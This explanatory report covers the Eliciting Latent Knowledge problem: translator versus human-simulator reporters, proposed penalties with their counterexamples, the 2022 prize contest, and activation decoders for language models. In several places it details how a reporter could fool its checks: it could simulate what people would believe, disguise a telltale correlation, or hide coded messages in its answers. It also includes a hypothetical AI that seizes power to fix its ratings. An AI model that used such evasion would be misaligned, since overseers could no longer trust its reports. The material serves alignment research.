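In the usual example of a mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI system represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but think it is unlikely to happen. If it did, ordinary science might be unusually good at relating the two sets of concepts, and the right translation would probably be fairly easy to identify. A model could also use higher-level concepts than people do. For instance, it could predict events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.

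They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which the model's variables are neither simply finer nor simply coarser than human ones. They point to large language models, in which researchers can recognise some of the internal computation but not much of the rest. In 2021 they thought that the unrecognised part might consist of human concepts nobody had located yet, and that some of it might have no short explanation at all.

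### How much the counterexamples prove

Both counterexamples are worst cases, like the Bayes net in the SmartVault argument. Christiano and colleagues focused on worst cases because a method that depends on people outsmarting AI systems could stop working soon after the systems reach human level, and developers might get no clear warning. They also thought a worst-case method might be easier to find than one for messy real systems, because they could test ideas on simple examples without waiting for experiments.

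The counterexamples give developers a reason not to rely on better labels alone, but they don't show how likely ordinary training is to produce a predictor with no recognisable concept of a diamond, or how often assisted research would require too many resources.

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables, so a simulator can arise without any concept mismatch. A mismatch still matters because it prevents developers from ruling out the simulator by having better-informed people label the hard cases. Friedl and colleagues add that it may be difficult even to define an honest answer about a variable that has no counterpart in the system's model.

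The post *Core assumptions of ELK* points out that the problem allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but also assumes that it knows about the diamond and that this knowledge is useful to it. The post concludes that the diamond must be, in some sense, a natural concept for both the predictor and people. Otherwise people would see no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and the problem could not be solved.

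This limits how extreme a relevant mismatch can be. If nothing in a predictor corresponds to the diamond, its wrong answers about the diamond would come from missing information rather than dishonesty. The counterexample is a problem when the predictor contains the information, but spread over so many unfamiliar variables that people can't find it.

Christiano and colleagues concede that people might find the translation even then. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand over the program, a computer to run it on, and a renderer that turns its output into video. It might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules. But by watching the program run alongside video of themselves walking and talking, people might recognise within a few years which parts stand for familiar things. Their understanding might "click into place" once they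 found the true correspondence.

This seems very plausible in the Game of Life, because anyone who ran the rules would soon notice a group of five cells travelling diagonally. It is less clear for a large, messy network. A false correspondence could also seem right, much as the label "fluffy white coat" seemed to explain a snow detector.

If people could reliably recognise the right correspondence, developers might be able to turn that judgment into a loss function for training the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people would recognise it for any model they might receive. Nobody would need to carry out the whole procedure if there were good reason to think that a team, or a tree of debates or sub-questions, could do so given enough time. They had no such description. Without one, people can train a reporter for an unfamiliar model that predicts well, using questions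 they can answer, but they have no assurance that the reporter will be the translator.

They found that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice usually hold one of two views. One is that getting models to report what they know will be easy, however intelligent the models become. On this view, either honesty will carry over from easy questions or another approach, such as interpretability, will work, and concept mismatch will never really come up. The experiments described earlier give this view mixed support.

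On the other view, the problem is real for superintelligent systems, but developers can put it off. They would train only weaker systems, using debate and similar methods to break tasks into pieces that people understand. Those systems would then help to solve the problem or make the situation more stable. Concept mismatch doesn't count against this plan if it appears only later. But the plan could fail if the weaker systems aren't useful enough, or if developers train stronger ones in the meantime.

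The worst-case work could be useful on either view, because it identifies failures to look for in experiments and when debate should not be trusted. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem could be solved.

### A plan that uses all the pieces

A reliable translator would not make imitative generalisation or amplification redundant, since someone would still have to find the model's knowledge and use it. Christiano and colleagues explain how a translator would work with these methods through a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI system is to have it bake cakes that people score from 1 to 10 for taste. An ordinary system trained this way, called Cakey, eventually stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

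The developers want the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, but without training a system to maximise cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Use imitative generalisation and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. Train a translator that links the model of the world in these instructions to human concepts, such as people being alive.
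3. Have a person with AI assistance use the instructions and the translator to score predicted futures.
4. Train a reward model on these scores, and use it to train a new system.

The second step is needed because the best instructions might be little more than "run this physics simulation". A person could follow them, bake superb cakes and predict that every cake will get a 10. But they couldn't distinguish a future in which people enjoy the cakes from one in which the police collect the ratings.

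In the third step, the person would favour futures that keep people safe and leave options open, and would leave the hardest decisions to people in the future, without having to work out what an ideal world would be like. Christiano and colleagues sketch one procedure for this, in which the person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and chooses the one they would most trust to decide what happens next. They might reject a version who has missed a meal, for instance. The chosen version then chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. The AI system predicts each choice and acts on its prediction of what the last person in the chain would want.

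Each choice in this chain depends mostly on plain facts that narrow questions can cover, such as whether someone is safe and fed. The people in a future should not grade it, because a system could then raise its score by making them easy to please. Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people face the same risk without AI, because their choices each day affect who will make their decisions tomorrow. This is true, but in ordinary life people make those choices themselves, whereas here a system would have to predict them. Christiano and colleagues think rough predictions would be enough, since the system mainly has to keep people safe and hold resources for them until they know what they want.

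They expected problems at every step, and thought the translator accounted for much of the whole plan's difficulty. Even if all four steps worked perfectly, the new system might behave well during training and then seek power once people relied on it.

### Models that learn or plan internally

The predictor, so far treated as an unfamiliar but fixed model of the world, might also learn while it works on a case. For example, after identifying the objects in the vault, it could train a small special-purpose model to simulate how they interact. This inner model would have latent knowledge of its own, and the predictor might build a different one for every case.

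To answer honestly, the outer reporter would need to train an inner reporter for each of these models. It could simply use gradient descent on the answers that a person would give, but this could produce a human simulator inside the reporter. The developers want honest answers, so they avoid this problem, if they can, when they train the outer reporter, but nothing in the training loss pushes the outer reporter to avoid it when training the inner ones.

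Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas. One is to use imitative generalisation to learn how to locate the inner learning process and show it to people. Developers could then apply to it whatever method had worked on the outer predictor, and use the results to label questions they couldn't have answered before. Another is to demand evidence with each answer. For example, if developers trusted an answer because it came from the fastest reporter that did well on the training questions, they could ask for similar evidence about the inner reporter. The last is to do nothing and hope that a method that makes the outer reporter honest also works on the inner one.

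A predictor might also plan. It could use an inner model to choose which calculations to run on an internal scratchpad, picking those it predicts will give the lowest loss. The paper argues that doing nothing probably wouldn't work here, because a powerful planner could probably tell which inputs might have come up in training and might behave very differently on the others.

Christiano also became interested in imitative generalisation because of planning systems. He started from the more worrying possibility that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own aims, and looked for ways to learn what the agent knows instead of learning the agent. This may be possible because the whole agent has to contain both the inner model and the machinery that plans with it, so the inner model alone may be simpler. A search for z might then find the inner model directly, and people with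 amplification could do the planning themselves.

But concept mismatch comes up again as soon as people have the inner model. Suppose the agent cared only about what its sensors show, which is easy to express in its own variables. People who received its model would know how to make the sensors show anything they liked. They still couldn't use the model to protect a diamond, or tell whether a plan the agent proposed was dangerous, until they had worked out how the model represents the diamond. This is why Christiano came to see translation as the most obvious core difficulty for the approach.

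A planner could also use its scratchpad to run new algorithms that build up their own latent knowledge, so developers would have to look for knowledge in both the scratchpad and the inner model. Christiano and colleagues left such cases for later because any solution would probably build on a solution for a fixed model. They had very little idea how much work would remain after that, and could not say whether concept mismatch made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

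## Training objectives meant to favour translation over simulating the questioner

For each source of labels so far, some version of the human simulator could match every label, however many were collected. A regulariser might still favour the translator, because it can penalise how a reporter arrives at its answers, for instance by penalising its size or running time. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues analysed five penalties theoretically. They assumed labels without errors, so that only the penalty distinguishes the translator from the simulator.

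### Penalties on size and time

The simplest penalty is on the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. The simulator needs a whole model of how people think the world works, including how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The difference should be larger still if developers train a separate reporter for one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, because the translator then needs very few definitions but the simulator still needs most of the human model. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

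However, the human model has a fixed size, while the translator's definitions can get longer as the predictor gets larger. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, a person may be fairly easy to define. The definition is longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Eventually the definition could take more information to specify than the whole human model.

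In the Game of Life version of the vault, the simulator is also the smaller program if the objects are large enough. The translator has to store the cell pattern of each object, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. The human description of how the object behaves, such as "moves diagonally", grows much more slowly.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with layers of physics is unrealistic, but they find it plausible that translating today's complicated networks would already take a lot of information. The simulator may also be smaller than it seems if the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people.

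A penalty on computation time can favour the translator, because the simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer a single question, while the translator can look up the answer. This advantage might also disappear with a large predictor. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question.

However, the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to infer what happened from the footage and actions. This reuse saves more computation as the inference problems get harder, and the world contains problems of any difficulty. A training set with enough hard problems might therefore make the translator faster than the simulator.

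The training questions would have to be hard for the simulator but within the predictor's ability. Recovering a message from its encrypted form is extremely hard for the simulator, but if the predictor can't do it either, the translator has no answer to look up. If the questions need only easy inference, the simulator's running time stays roughly constant, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that avoids both problems, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

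### Penalties on what the reporter reads

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. The simulator needs this forecast, but the translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

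Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen tears. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator cannot answer until the predictor also predicts whether the screen will tear before the footage ends.

Sometimes, though, the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. For example, a thief might first make the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the time of the tampering, the predictor cannot yet determine whether there will be a theft, but it can determine that people won't believe in one. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show that either the diamond will stay or people will think it has stayed. If this shortcut ever helps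 in training, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will miss the undetectable theft.

Another penalty relies on the translator being like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In a different predictor, those variables would represent something else and the answers would be nonsense. The simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding

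log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

to the objective, together with a penalty for size or time. A reporter "works" with a predictor if, roughly, people find its answers plausible given the predictions.

The logarithm measures how much information the reporter provides about the predictor. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a predictor, and the reporter works with only eight of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Given the reporter, specifying the right predictor takes only three more bits, 997 fewer than without it. A translator may have many parameters, but they also describe much of the predictor, so specifying the two together might take fewer bits than specifying the predictor and the simulator.

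A simulator could get round this by storing a description of the predictor it expects. Before each answer, it would check a few details of the actual predictor and answer nonsensically if they didn't match, so it would work with only one predictor. The description takes a lot of information to store if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor that simulates low-level physics may contain a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Its description is then short, while translation can still be long and slow.

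This counterexample may fail because a good predictor must also specify how the world starts out, including what the people in it are like, and that can't be described briefly. Christiano and colleagues did not think this would make the penalty work, but they considered the question open.

### A suspicious correlation

People may also notice a problem by comparing a reporter's answers across many cases, even if each answer looks reasonable on its own. For example, a reporter might describe tampering in a scene where it is obvious, but not in another with nearly the same actions and footage. That would suggest that it reports only tampering people can detect.

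Christiano and colleagues also give a less obvious example. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. In an ordinary case, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Let X be some harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. People can observe X but don't know that it helps to corrupt the camera, so given X they still assign a probability of 1% to tampering and 2% to "the diamond looks safe". The predictor's model includes this mechanism and assigns them 49% and 50%.

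The simulator takes the 50% from the predictor's forecast of the footage, then explains the footage as a person would. If the diamond looks safe, either the vault stopped the thief or somebody tampered with the camera, and people consider the two about equally likely. The simulator therefore gives each a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%. It gives a very low probability to both happening, because either one alone would explain the footage.

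| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's answers therefore contain a strong negative correlation that the translator's do not. The 0.5% in the simulator's row comes from the 2021 report. If people treat the two events as independent before they see the footage, the figure should be about 0.25%, which would make the correlation a little stronger.

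Penalising this correlation would favour the translator. Developers can predict the sign of the simulator's correlation by checking whether people underestimate or overestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. It is negative if they underestimate this, as they do here, and positive if they overestimate it. The translator's answers may be correlated too, for instance because the vault lacks the resources to stop the thief and tamper with the camera at the same time. But whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, the simulator's correlation is more negative than the translator's.

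A reporter could learn to hide this sign. It would start with the simulator's probabilities, look for features like X that are likely to produce a suspicious correlation, and shift the probabilities in the opposite direction without changing the forecast of the footage. In the example, it could put tampering at 29%, a safe diamond at 29% and both at 8.6%. The two events are now independent, and the chance of at least one is still about 50% (29% + 29% − 8.6%). The reporter passes the check but still puts tampering 20 percentage points too low.

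To shift the probabilities in the right direction, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor on many other inputs would be slow, but a smaller model might be enough. Suppose the human net has N variables, the predictor has 10¹²N, and a third model with 2N variables is good enough to reveal many human mistakes. The reporter could then run the third model many times and still finish sooner than the translator.

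Developers could make cheating harder by choosing which inputs to compare at random. The reporter's answers would then have to be consistent with its answers to a vast number of other possible questions, and honesty might be the quickest way to achieve this. Christiano and colleagues thought some consistency check might give the translator a large speed advantage, but they suspected that some way of cheating would always exist. If none did, consistency would be enough to determine the truth. The experiments that trained models on their own labels had the same limitation.

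### Making the translator pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a method for a model that predicts people as part of its task. A penalty on size favours the simulator in such a model, because only the translator needs additional rules that connect words to the model's own picture of the world. Christiano proposed specifying these rules first and using them to determine part of the model of people, since people mostly use words according to the rules.

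The model has one picture of the world and two outputs, or *heads*. One is meant to be the translator and the other predicts what a person would answer. In an idealised version, a random process fills in the model in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
2. Choose the rest at random, and keep trying until the two heads agree on the training questions.

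Christiano illustrated the accounting with invented figures. The world model takes a trillion bits, the translator 10,000 and the simulator 1,000.

| Model | Information needed, in bits |
|---|---|
| World model and simulator | N + 1,000 |
| World model and translator | N + 10,000 |
| World model and both heads, without requiring agreement | N + 11,000 |
| World model and both heads, requiring agreement | (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 |

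The saving of 10,000 bits assumes that only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible models of people would use words as the translator does. If so, requiring agreement picks out these models without the 10,000 bits otherwise needed to specify them, and the two-headed model needs the same amount of information as the simulator alone.

To break the tie, Christiano added a more careful way of labelling, in which people use extra recordings and help from AI systems. This produces correct labels for some questions that an ordinary person would get wrong. The first head has to match all the labels, including these, so it can't simulate an ordinary person. The two heads need to agree only on questions that an ordinary person answers correctly.

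It could still simulate the careful labellers, which might take 2,000 bits. But careful and ordinary labellers usually give the same answers, so requiring the heads to agree would rule out few models and save few bits. If it saved less than 1,000 bits, the pair with the translator would need less information.

These assumptions are demanding. Christiano wrote in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that he didn't think this method had succeeded, but that he was reasonably optimistic that another approach could address the same problems.

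### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger worked on these ideas with Christiano and wrote about the problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Many of these problems arise because a model can use the second head to impose other conditions, and may save more bits by doing so.

For example, a model could use the second head to check that one part of each training example can be predicted from the other. Only a quite accurate world model can pass this check, so requiring the check saves the bits needed to specify much of that model, perhaps including how people use language. The model with the translator could add the same check. But if the check already determines how people use language, requiring the heads to agree saves nothing more, and specifying the translator takes the full 10,000 bits. Hubinger considered this probably the most fatal problem for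 the original method.

His repair was to require agreement on all possible inputs, not only those in the training set, so that the condition would carry no information about the data. But people would answer some of these questions wrongly, so the condition has to be limited to questions they should be able to understand. A model can then meet the condition by representing people who understand nothing, in which case the heads never have to agree and the saving disappears. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and thinks it is essentially fatal to the repaired version. It might help to require agreement on basic facts about the world, if someone could define these without using a model of people, which he did not expect to be very difficult.

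The agreement condition can also distort the model of people in other ways. It is hard to work out what people would say if they had lived for a million years. A model can avoid having to do so by representing people as never choosing to live that long, which makes it easier for the heads to agree. Nothing in the training data would contradict this representation. The accounting also assumes that dividing the model correctly between the two stages adds almost nothing to the total, which may be false.

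These objections show that the saving could easily disappear, but they depend on guesses about how many bits each part would take. Both sides reason about an idealised learner that prefers short descriptions, and gradient descent may behave quite differently.

A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that an open question can have many honest answers. A reporter has to know what the questioner cares about to choose among them, and that may require something very close to a human simulator. The reply was that the reporter could be limited to closed questions about what the model believes, and people could use debate to decide which of several true answers is most useful. The reader thought this mostly moved the problem to whoever judges the debate. The problem hardly matters for the SmartVault, since "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is a closed question.

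The SmartVault report contains a more general version of Christiano's method. The reporter would store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, instead of a full definition of a diamond in the predictor's variables. A search would then look for something in the predictor that fits all of these facts. This could take far less information than either the full definition or the human simulator. But the simulator's version of "diamond" fits the facts too, so the search also needs some way to exclude it. Christiano and colleagues hoped a model could learn one, but weren't sure one exists.

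### Separating the translator from its shortcuts

Some penalties might come close to working. In the example of the thief who tampers with the camera first, the fastest reporter may still contain a translator for cases where the shortcut doesn't help, but it gives wrong answers because it also uses the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues were particularly hopeful about combining consistency checks with penalties on computation time and on reading variables that the predictor computes late. Even so, they gave less than a 50% chance that improved versions would make the typical bad reporter use a translator in this way.

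If developers knew all the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scores well when a reporter combines it with those shortcuts. The simulator would score worse, provided that the best strategy includes a translator. The developers would then remove the shortcuts and use the translator alone. But they won't know the shortcuts in advance, because these depend on details of the predictor, the training data and how people think.

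Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest using imitative generalisation to find them. People with AI assistance would try to maximise their score on the whole objective, including the penalties, and the search would look for information that helps them do this. It might find a translator for the predictor's variables and, separately, the rule "if the camera will show a safe diamond whatever happens, answer yes". They would use both to score well, but somebody who later wants to know where the diamond is would use only the translator.

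This proposal depends on people knowing which pieces are shortcuts, but that may be easier than judging the answers. A person who reads the rule about the camera can see that it has nothing to do with where the diamond is, even if they could never detect the tampering.

It also assumes that imitative generalisation can find useful rules at least as well as ordinary gradient descent, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because people's judgment about which rules make sense should help the search. But putting the rules in a form people can use may take more resources than training one network that combines them. If it does, ordinary training would find better shortcuts with the same resources, and the method would not be competitive.

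### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, and paid out $274,000 in total. A proposal could win a prize if it avoided all the counterexamples the organisation had published. The results post then gave new counterexamples to the winning proposals, so the prizes are not evidence that any of them works.

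Several proposals reward reporters whose answers contain information about what is happening. The simplest rewards answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a reporter that simulates the questioner gives the same answer about a real diamond and a perfect fake. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being any more accurate.

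A better version rewards answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random stories are much less useful for this, but the reporter could send the second system a coded message through the wording of its answers, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can limit the wording and leave out irrelevant questions. Even then, whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many details open, and the reporter's answers about them could carry a code. It is less clear that a reporter could do this easily, and the organisation treated the claim that it could as an additional pessimistic assumption.

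Another winning proposal penalised sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to block the camera with a screen that shows a safe diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and on each later attempt it takes half as long as the time before. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, and the translator gives nearly the same answers about them, but the simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

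To use this, developers have to measure how similar two situations are, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to one of them would barely change the predictor's state, yet it could reverse the situation described. The translator's answers would then change more than the simulator's. The Alignment Research Center had not found a measure of similarity that avoids this problem.

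Some entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last. The first would be so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers would penalise each predictor's reporter for how much it differs from the previous one. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates.

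The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second way of predicting alongside the first. In the Game of Life, it might track whole objects at first and later begin to track individual cells as well. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the translator immediately needs a new set of definitions for it. Adding a human simulator for that part may be a smaller change than adding those definitions. The reporter could then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest. Developers could look for such abrupt changes in real networks, and the proposal would be more promising if these changes were rare.

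The Alignment Research Center had already considered most of the approaches it received and was surprised at how similar they were. The similarity may mean that the easy ideas have run out, but it may also be because all the entrants were responding to the same report.

### Explaining why answers are consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about an approach they could describe only vaguely. The translator and a good simulator may both give answers that match people's expectations. The translator's answers match because the predictor has learned the relationships that people expect, while the simulator's match largely because it searches for a story in which those relationships hold.

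For example, people expect that if the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it will probably still be there after eleven. One part of the predictor might represent the diamond at ten minutes and another at eleven, with a strong connection between them. That connection would be a short explanation of why the translator's answers fit this expectation. An explanation for the simulator would be longer, because it would have to show why the predicted footage has certain regularities and then how these lead the simulator to give answers that people expect.

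Developers could therefore search for a reporter together with an explanation of why it is consistent, and apply the penalty to the explanation. They might favour short explanations, or ones that rely more on the predictor than on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues also consider treating the explanation as evidence about whether the reporter has matched the predictor's variables to the right human concepts. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much more likely such an explanation is for a correct match than for a random reporter. An explanation of the simulator's consistency would be weak evidence, because the simulator searches for a consistent story anyway.

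This test might be hard to cheat on, because if a reporter worked out how to look consistent, the explanation would have to include its reasoning about the checks. But Christiano and colleagues had no good definition of an explanation, which developers would need to compute the penalty, and did not know how to measure whether answers are consistent *because of* the predictor. In their account, running the model on many inputs and observing consistent answers also counts as an explanation, though a very long one.

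### Using several imperfect penalties

Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and training data if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They would treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter described tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely acting as a human simulator, so if only one reporter gives a warning that a person wouldn't have given, it may be the only one translating.

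With this rule, only one reporter has to flag each problem, so developers can try a risky penalty without making the whole group worse. The rule stops working if developers train reporters to give alarming answers, or to disagree for the sake of variety. Some contest entrants suggested the opposite rule, selecting reporters whose answers agree with the others'. That would not help if most reporters were simulators, because their answers would agree with one another.

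Christiano and colleagues would have included penalties on running time, size and the number of compatible predictors, along with the strongest consistency checks they could find. They would also have added questions that a reporter can answer easily if it knows what happened, but only slowly if it has to infer what a person would think. They had no general method for devising the checks or the questions, and would have relied on highly skilled labellers. They expected the whole approach to fail for large enough models that learn or plan internally. Given more time, they would also have trained reporters on weaker data and tested them against people whose labels were not used in training.

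## Language models that describe another model's activations

Christiano and colleagues worked out their penalties for a hypothetical predictor. Since 2024, researchers have been training something close to a reporter for real language models, called an *activation decoder*. This is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations or answer questions about them. Like the reporter in the SmartVault, it has access to what the other model has computed. Training it also raises the same problem as training the reporter, because developers have to reward good descriptions without being able to look up what an activation means.

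### How an activation gets into the decoder

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. After every layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for that token, which the next layer reads and adds to. A decoder takes in some of these lists.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested their decoders on models trained to play Taboo, which give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Getting the word out takes four steps:

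1. Run the Taboo model, called the *target*, on a prompt and record its activations v₁ to v_K at K tokens, all from one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the decoder that contains the layer's number, K placeholder characters and a question about the secret word.
3. Run the decoder on this prompt and, after its second layer, add one recorded activation at each placeholder.
4. Let the decoder write its answer in the ordinary way.

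The third step changes the decoder's own activation hᵢ at placeholder i to

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The scaling gives every recorded activation the same length as the one it joins, so the decoder can accept vectors from different layers. The decoder starts as a copy of the target's base model, which means it already uses much the same internal code. Training then adjusts a small set of added parameters to make the wanted answers more probable.

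Where those wanted answers come from is the main difference between the decoders that researchers have built.

### Questions with known answers

In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, the answers used for training are known in advance. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the target model processes a "control prompt", such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, designed to put a certain attribute into its activations. An off-the-shelf language model writes the prompts and matching questions and answers, and the decoder learns to answer the questions from the target's activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce the method from the released code and checkpoint.

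Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on LatentQA's questions and two other kinds of data. The first is seven existing classification tasks, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive. In the second, which needs no labels, the decoder gets activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The full set has about a million examples, and training a decoder for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

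They tested these decoders on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. On Taboo, the decoder named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It also matched or beat the best methods that only prompt the model on two of the three families of secrets. These are useful results for a decoder not trained on secret-keeping models, but 21% is still low, and the decoder gives an answer even without a good basis for one.

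In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of the guessing on LatentQA's questions. Many are about a detail of a complicated prompt that may not be retrievable from the activations, so training rewards the decoder for making something up. They instead have a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

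This change raised the decoder's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The decoder still hallucinated frequently, and in many settings a person could get the same insight by reading the target's written reasoning.

### Text from which the activation can be rebuilt

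Another way to score a description needs no answers at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. A *reconstructor* sees only z and tries to produce h again. The verbaliser gets the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

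where ĥ is the reconstruction, so it earns more for text that lets the reconstructor get closer. Older methods break an activation into entries from a learned dictionary that somebody has to label afterwards, whereas here, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, an English description takes the place of the code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

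FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

The reconstruction score is 0 for a reconstructor that gets no information from the text and 1 for a perfect one. Their models started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable English. If the verbaliser swapped "real" and "fake" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reward would be the same. The words keep their meanings because both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting into a private code. Claude wrote those summaries from the visible text, guessing what a language model would be thinking about. The verbaliser therefore starts out as a kind of simulated reader, which is a reason for caution in a case like the SmartVault,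 where the visible evidence is misleading. The later reward for reconstruction encourages the verbaliser to go beyond that starting point, but nobody can tell from the reward alone whether its new words mean what people take them to mean.

The scheme closely resembles a proposal from the 2022 contest to reward a reporter for helping a second system guess the predictor's activations. The counterexample to that proposal was a reporter that sends coded messages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructed activations only slightly less accurate, so the wording probably didn't contain much hidden information.

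That test doesn't cover the other version of the counterexample, in which the code is in the *claims*, because a paraphrase preserves the claims. One result is compatible with a mild form of this version. Descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a Korean chronicle that a text on Korean history never mentions. Deleting false claims related to the topic hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones, though less than deleting true claims. Related false claims therefore seem to carry some information for the reconstructor. It seems more likely that they just indicate the general subject than that they form a code, but in either case a reader who takes them literally will believe something false.

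*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that reconstruction may do little to prevent this. In 40 conversations, the true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when it was compared with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the vault example, this would be like reliably recognising which scene a report describes but hardly noticing that someone had changed "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

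Another limitation is that two descriptions can get the same reward even when they fit quite different sets of activations, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In one dimension, suppose one description fits activations that are +1 or −1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1. Lek and colleagues propose rewarding a description according to the whole distribution of activations it implies, which could distinguish the two.

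They also found that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims. The two groups evaluated the text differently, so their results may not conflict, but neither result suggests that more training will remove the false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a language model rewards claims it can verify and penalises ones it can refute. Accuracy improved substantially on claims that could be checked against the context. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method also brings back the problem from the start of this report, because the judge can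 check only claims about the text, and accuracy on those may not carry over to claims about what the model is thinking.

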